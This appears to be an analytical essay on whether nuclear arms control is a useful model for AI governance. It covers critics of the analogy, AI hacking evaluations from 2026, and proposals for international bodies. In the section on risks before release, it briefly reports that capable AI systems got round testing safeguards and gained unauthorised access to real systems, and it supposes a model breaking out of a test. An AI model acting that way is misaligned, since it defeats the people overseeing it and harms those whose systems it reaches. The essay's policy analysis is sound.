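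Hendrycks and colleagues reach this point through what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI does all the research needed to build better AI. If a developer ran 10,000 copies of a model that did world-class research at 100 times human speed, it would have the equivalent of a million researchers. They allow generously for bottlenecks by assuming that this would make progress only ten times faster, in which case a decade of AI development would take a year.

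By the same arithmetic, a short lead matters more. If one country starts such a recursion six months before its rival, then by the time the rival begins, the leader has systems that would have taken five years to develop at the old pace. Whether it could turn them into a monopoly depends on how quickly it could build and deploy weapons in those six months.

Horowitz counters the two most specific examples in his 2026 article, although he doesn't mention Hendrycks and colleagues. To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker must track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they move. Underwater drones that hunt submarines have little space and power, and signals travel poorly through water. Watching even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines use would take a very large number of sensors, with better batteries and smaller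 electronics.

He concedes that the risks would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that, since they describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation, which would presumably include batteries and sensors. But a country would still have to build the sensors and lay them on the seabed, and a rival might notice. The case for a strategic monopoly is therefore weaker for weapons that need factories and ships than for software weapons.

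### Hacking as the hard case

Cyberweapons are software, and AI's hacking skills improved very quickly in 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company gave about 50 partners access so that they could strengthen their defences. In a statement quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Mythos Problem Simply Explained*, Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

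Commentators soon revived the nuclear analogy. Krishnan (2026) titled his article in War on the Rocks *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*. The guests on ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, one of whom advises Anthropic, discussed whether Mythos would change the war in Ukraine if only Ukraine had it.

Anthropic's lead was short. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* says OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind. Yet on 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved 71.4% of its hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, according to Digital Today. Both models also completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders.

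A sharper threshold appeared in December. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, built without a planted route in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Real targets would often be harder, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Still, the institute had spent five months building the network and had expected it to hold for much longer.

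GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the models on either side of the jump from no successes to all successes, differed by degree in tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top tier. An attack on a whole network succeeds only if every necessary step does, so a gradual improvement in skill can produce a sudden change in the result.

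Performance also mattered after the threshold. GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours and $429 to break into Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released about two and a half months later, needed 15.4 hours and $168.

Rivals who follow within months can still be much less capable. The institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, models four to seven months behind, as the best open-weight ones were, can complete tasks only 36% to 55% as long. That gap may determine whether an attack on a well-protected network succeeds.

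A lead like this has binary strategic value only if the leader can use it to do something lasting. An attacker might destroy power transformers that take years to replace, or steal secrets that stay useful. A government might also use its lead in AI to extend it, through the recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Otherwise the advantage fades, because rivals acquire similar models and defenders use them to repair their software. Nobody appears to have turned the lead of April 2026 into lasting dominance, but this is weak evidence, since Anthropic used it for defence and is not a state trying to subdue its rivals.

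On the evidence so far, Horowitz and Kahn are right about competition between great powers in hacking, where a country that reached a given level a few months late did not lose everything. Their argument is weaker for terrorists, who don't need to be ahead of anyone. If a future model could reliably guide a small group through making a dangerous pathogen, it would be just as useful to that group five years later, when much better models existed, unless vaccines and other defences had improved. In that respect it would be like the oldest atomic bomb, even though the value of AI in general rises gradually with its capability.

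### Later essays and overtaken expectations

Three months after the AI Frontiers essay, Horowitz and Kahn turned to the exception they had conceded. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 26 September 2025), they argued that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent and that the United States should treat the AI race with China as a marathon. Researchers couldn't agree on what artificial general intelligence meant, so nobody knew where the finish line was. Progress would probably be iterative, as with other general-purpose technologies. Electricity took well over a century to get from Benjamin Franklin's experiments to most homes, and nobody captured the world market for it. A German invented the modern combustion engine in 1876, but the American company Ford was the first to dominate the car market because it was better at production. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that Washington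 should put more effort into using AI, in both government and business, while still pursuing more advanced systems.

The advice about adoption doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives. The historical examples are less useful for judging whether superintelligence could give one country a lasting lead, because engines and power stations couldn't do the research that improved them. People who expect an intelligence recursion think AI will do the research that improves AI.

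Some of Horowitz and Kahn's description of the technology is now out of date. They wrote that the most advanced language models still had many of the weaknesses of 2022 models, including "shallow reasoning" and "brittle generalization". But Constantin reports that in the Zero Energy test, models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools during attacks that typically lasted 15 hours or more, which is hard to describe as shallow reasoning.

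Horowitz's 2026 article is about AI built for specific tasks, not artificial general intelligence. To show how much experts disagree about the pace of progress, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which AI researchers expected, on average, that a machine would be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years. The answers ranged from about 15 years to almost 85. By the end of 2026, nine years after the survey, AI had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, sooner than even the early end of the researchers' range.

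This is also relevant to his concession about submarines and missile launchers. AI has advanced faster than most of those experts assumed, which meets half of the condition he set for taking the danger more seriously. The other half concerns batteries, communications and the speed of the weapons, and progress in mathematics or hacking is little evidence of progress in those areas.

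## Whether the differences make the nuclear model useless, and what the essay would put in its place

Even if AI differs from nuclear technology in all the ways Horowitz and Kahn describe, whether a nuclear-style policy would fail depends on which parts of the nuclear model it borrows. A plan to deny chips to most countries needs a scarce input like uranium, so the lack of one counts heavily against it. But a hotline between governments doesn't need a scarce input, and neither does a rule that operators must prove a plant is safe before they switch it on. Horowitz and Kahn explain why the lack of such an input would undermine an export cartel, but they conclude that governance based on "nuclear frameworks" in general is unlikely to succeed.

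### What the comparison is good for

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has given the fullest defence of the comparison. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), she reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, including AI's generality, but argues that researchers use the comparison in several ways that don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

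Some researchers take concepts from the nuclear model. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of a nuclear arms race with one of a patent race. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

Others draw warnings from nuclear history. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international body would have controlled the raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and they expect countries that are behind in AI to react the same way to similar plans. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and argues that an AI developer therefore shouldn't postpone safety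 work in the hope that secrecy will protect its lead. Hatz adds that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered giving up national control of the most powerful technology they had. Emery-Xu and colleagues draw on that period when they propose an "NPT+", which would limit the spread of advanced AI, set rules for its use and share its benefits.

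Hatz's reply shows that the differences alone don't make the nuclear model useless, but it doesn't weaken the case against copying institutions. She reports that most analyses of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits: software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, private companies matter more, and the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules. These criticisms apply to OpenAI's founders because they were proposing an institution. The plans of the 1940s may widen the range of policies people consider, but most of those plans failed, which fits Horowitz and Kahn's complaint that the analogy inflates expectations.

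Her sample is also limited to works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, so nearly all the researchers in it had already found the comparison worth pursuing. Their work can't show how often the comparison misleads policymakers.

The review's discussion of domestic safety is the most awkward part for Horowitz and Kahn. Nuclear power regulators expect operators to show that certain risks stay below preset limits, and Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to have the same duty. This duty is part of nuclear governance but has little to do with non-proliferation, and it closely resembles the drug approval that Horowitz and Kahn recommend.

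### Replies to the essay and to other critics

Horowitz and Kahn's essay seems to have drawn no article-length rebuttal. The most direct reply is the reader comment from someone who claimed to have worked on the non-proliferation agreements. The commenter also doubted that strategic dominance depends on a super-weapon, arguing that Rome, Persia and later the European sea powers owed much of their dominance to better transport. The commenter added that different nuclear dangers, including "dirty" bombs made with reactor material, each needed a different kind of agency, which suggests there was never a single nuclear framework to copy or reject.

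In their September 2025 defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja respond to critics other than Horowitz and Kahn. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had argued that MAIM would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence, partly because a state might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage sets a project back regardless of who did it, so the threat can deter even if the attacker can't be identified. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, had objected that a country loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a country that carried on would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. David Abecassis feared that AI could improve itself within days or weeks, before rivals could react, but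 Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to take months or years.

Hendrycks and Khoja also note that nuclear deterrence has succeeded even though its assumptions fit reality imperfectly. But if MAIM works by a different mechanism, as they insist, that success is only weak evidence that MAIM would work.

### Was the nuclear regime an export cartel?

"Export cartel" is a good description of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the group is only part of the regime. Exporters began to coordinate only in 1974, six years after the NPT, after India tested a nuclear device. Until then, the United States spread civil nuclear technology widely through Atoms for Peace. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that the early treaty was like a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier".

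A cartel also can't explain why countries that can already make bomb material don't build a bomb. Japan has a large stock of separated plutonium, and Germany and the Netherlands have enrichment plants. Robichaud counts about two dozen countries that keep some capacity to build nuclear weapons as a hedge. He thinks there are only nine nuclear states mainly because most of the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against the bomb.

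Export controls made nuclear weapons harder to build, and the threat of sanctions and of air strikes, like Israel's on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, made building them riskier. Allies under American or Soviet protection had less need for a bomb of their own. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. After India's test, the CIA listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have done so since, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

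According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when Washington and Moscow were each vulnerable to the other and both saw an advantage in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Those countries got civil nuclear technology in return, but Hatz and her co-author note in their series on Atoms for Peace that sharing it sped up proliferation in some cases.

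Horowitz and Kahn mention one of these factors, the global consensus on nuclear dangers, which they trace to the use of the bomb. But the Baruch Plan stalled within a year and a half of Hiroshima. Robichaud thinks it took three decades, and shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, to produce a stronger and more universal regime. If consensus grew along with the institutions, its absence today is weaker evidence against starting to build institutions for AI.

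The two accounts have different implications for AI policy. If the cartel was the main reason nuclear weapons didn't spread further, governments should look for chokepoints in AI, and the spread of trained models is a nearly fatal problem for that approach. If states mostly chose restraint, governments should ask what would make a state hold back.

Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its reactors, but a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose its uses in medicine, industry and defence, which no ally's promise of protection could replace. A bargain like Eisenhower's also needs a clear line between civil and military activity, which AI lacks. Hatz and her co-author add that nobody can yet reliably verify the safety of advanced AI.

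They suggest "if-then commitments" instead, under which development continues unless tests find a dangerous capability that the parties have defined in advance. A country would then have to restrict only certain abilities, such as detailed help with pathogens. This answers much of Horowitz and Kahn's objection about generality, but it works only if tests reliably detect the ability and both Washington and Beijing want the restriction. Boudreaux and colleagues think a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

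### Four other models

Horowitz and Kahn would rather upgrade existing institutions than create new frameworks. They name an American regulator, two UN agencies and a treaty as models. These four have very different powers, but Horowitz and Kahn don't explain what each would do for AI.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and can halt a trial in people or withdraw an approval. The AI counterpart would be a licensing agency for the most capable models. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, proposed something similar two years before Horowitz and Kahn, with release in stages, robust audits and an assessment of the product's direct and indirect effects. The FDA's authority covers the American market, so a foreign developer that didn't want American customers could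 ignore an AI agency with the same reach.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum safety standards for aviation and audits how well countries enforce them, but it can't ground an aircraft. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, national regulators grounded the model one after another in March 2019, starting with China's. ICAO's audits matter because countries can refuse entry to airlines from a state with poor oversight. In 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines after an audit found serious problems in Thailand.

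An ICAO for AI would write standards for developers and audit national AI regulators, and members could keep out models from countries that failed the audit. This is the most promising of the four answers to the cartel argument, because members can withhold access to their markets without controlling a scarce input. It would work for companies that want to sell abroad, but it wouldn't stop anyone from downloading an open-weight model.

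The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates radio frequencies and satellite orbits by treaty and publishes voluntary technical standards, but it can't switch off a transmitter. In 2023 its Radio Regulations Board sided with Iran over Starlink internet terminals operating there without permission, and the terminals kept working. An AI counterpart could standardise safety tests and incident reports. Afina and Lewis like the ITU because its members regularly revise its rules. But the 2023 and 2027 conferences for revising the radio treaty are almost four years apart, which is very slow compared with the growth of AI's hacking skills.

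The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea governs how states behave, including where their ships may pass. Its courts can issue binding rulings but cannot enforce them, and China rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea. A similar treaty for AI might set rules for how states use it, such as a ban on using it to attack hospitals or power grids, and create a tribunal for disputes.

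The convention also created the International Seabed Authority, which Horowitz and Kahn don't mention. Companies need its approval to mine the seabed beyond national waters, and its council can order an emergency halt to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. An AI body with those powers would license dangerous projects worldwide. It would be close to what OpenAI's founders wanted and in some ways stronger than the IAEA. One weakness of the seabed regime is that the United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump told officials to speed up permits for deep-sea mining under American law.

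Apart from the seabed authority, none of the international bodies on this list can stop something dangerous any better than the IAEA can. They all depend on national governments for enforcement, so states would still need to agree even if a model from aviation or telecommunications replaced the nuclear one.

### Risks before release

Horowitz and Kahn write that existing rules already cover almost every area in which companies and governments might apply AI, from consumer products and bank loans to weapons testing. That's a good reason to let medical regulators judge medical AI. But some of the most serious risks arise before any customer uses a model, when a bank supervisor, for example, has no authority over it. Thieves might steal its weights, its developer might use it internally for dangerous research, or it might break out of a test. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier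 AI Models*, a September 2026 joint appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland, wrote that capable systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

An FDA-style agency could address some of these risks by requiring evidence before release and supervising trials. But the FDA mostly does not regulate early laboratory research, and AI may become dangerous at that stage. An agency that supervised training and internal use would be closer to a nuclear safety regulator, which oversees a reactor from construction onwards. It would also be a new framework, at least in the United States, where no agency licenses general-purpose AI models. Horowitz and Kahn can either rely on existing sector regulators, which leaves a gap before release, or fill that gap with the kind of new institution they hoped to avoid.

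The European Union's AI Act is a partial exception. It draws on product-safety law and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, though only if they place those models on the European market.

A country can also use its existing powers to stop a model, as the United States did with its export-control order of June 2026, but other countries may still want an international body. After that order, a member of the Dutch parliament asked whether Europeans had lost access purely because of an American decision, with no say and no right of appeal, and the Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) answered yes.

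### Does an "IAEA for AI" displace better work?

Horowitz and Kahn argue that time and energy spent on nuclear-style institutions are lost to more practical solutions. Afina and Lewis similarly complained in 2023 that fear of catastrophe was drawing public attention away from harms AI was already doing, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries. Both claims are plausible, since few officials understand AI and diplomats have limited time. But Horowitz and Kahn give no example of a standard that was delayed because the people writing it were designing an inspectorate. The two kinds of work also don't always conflict. Afina and Lewis themselves favoured an international agency, modelled on the UN's climate panel or built out of the ITU.

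By late 2026, many politicians wanted both. On 16 September, AFP published *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The next day, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments had managed before.

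The joint appeal followed on 21 September, with signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for common standards. They also asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, noted a day later that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped to broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

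Seven weeks after the September appeal, six governments signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), as did companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, and comply with safety standards under national authorities. This is much like the work Horowitz and Kahn recommend. Five of the six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, but not France) had also signed the appeal, so their interest in a new institution had not kept them from working on standards. This evidence is limited, because promises are easy to make and neither the United States nor China signed.

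The executives whom Horowitz and Kahn criticised have moved closer to the essay's position. In *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, Constantin (2026) reports that Hassabis, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all called for independent tests before release and a single US-led body to set standards and certify compliance. Amodei wanted an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block a release.

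Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru in October that an AI counterpart to the IAEA was unlikely, because verifying a comprehensive ban was technically almost impossible. His objection applies less to inspections of only the largest data centres.

In November 2026, Perry World House, the centre that Horowitz directed when the essay appeared, launched a project that would use cooperation on AI to make nuclear war less likely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February, and the NPT's review conference had ended in May without an agreed outcome. Perry World House doubts that Cold War arms control can be rebuilt for three nuclear peers, but it sees an opening for diplomacy on how AI affects nuclear weapons, with measures that Beijing might also accept. It argues that the speed of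 AI development is less of an obstacle than people think, because armed forces adopt new technology slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. Commercial involvement can even help, since companies' testing standards are partly public and negotiators can refer to them.
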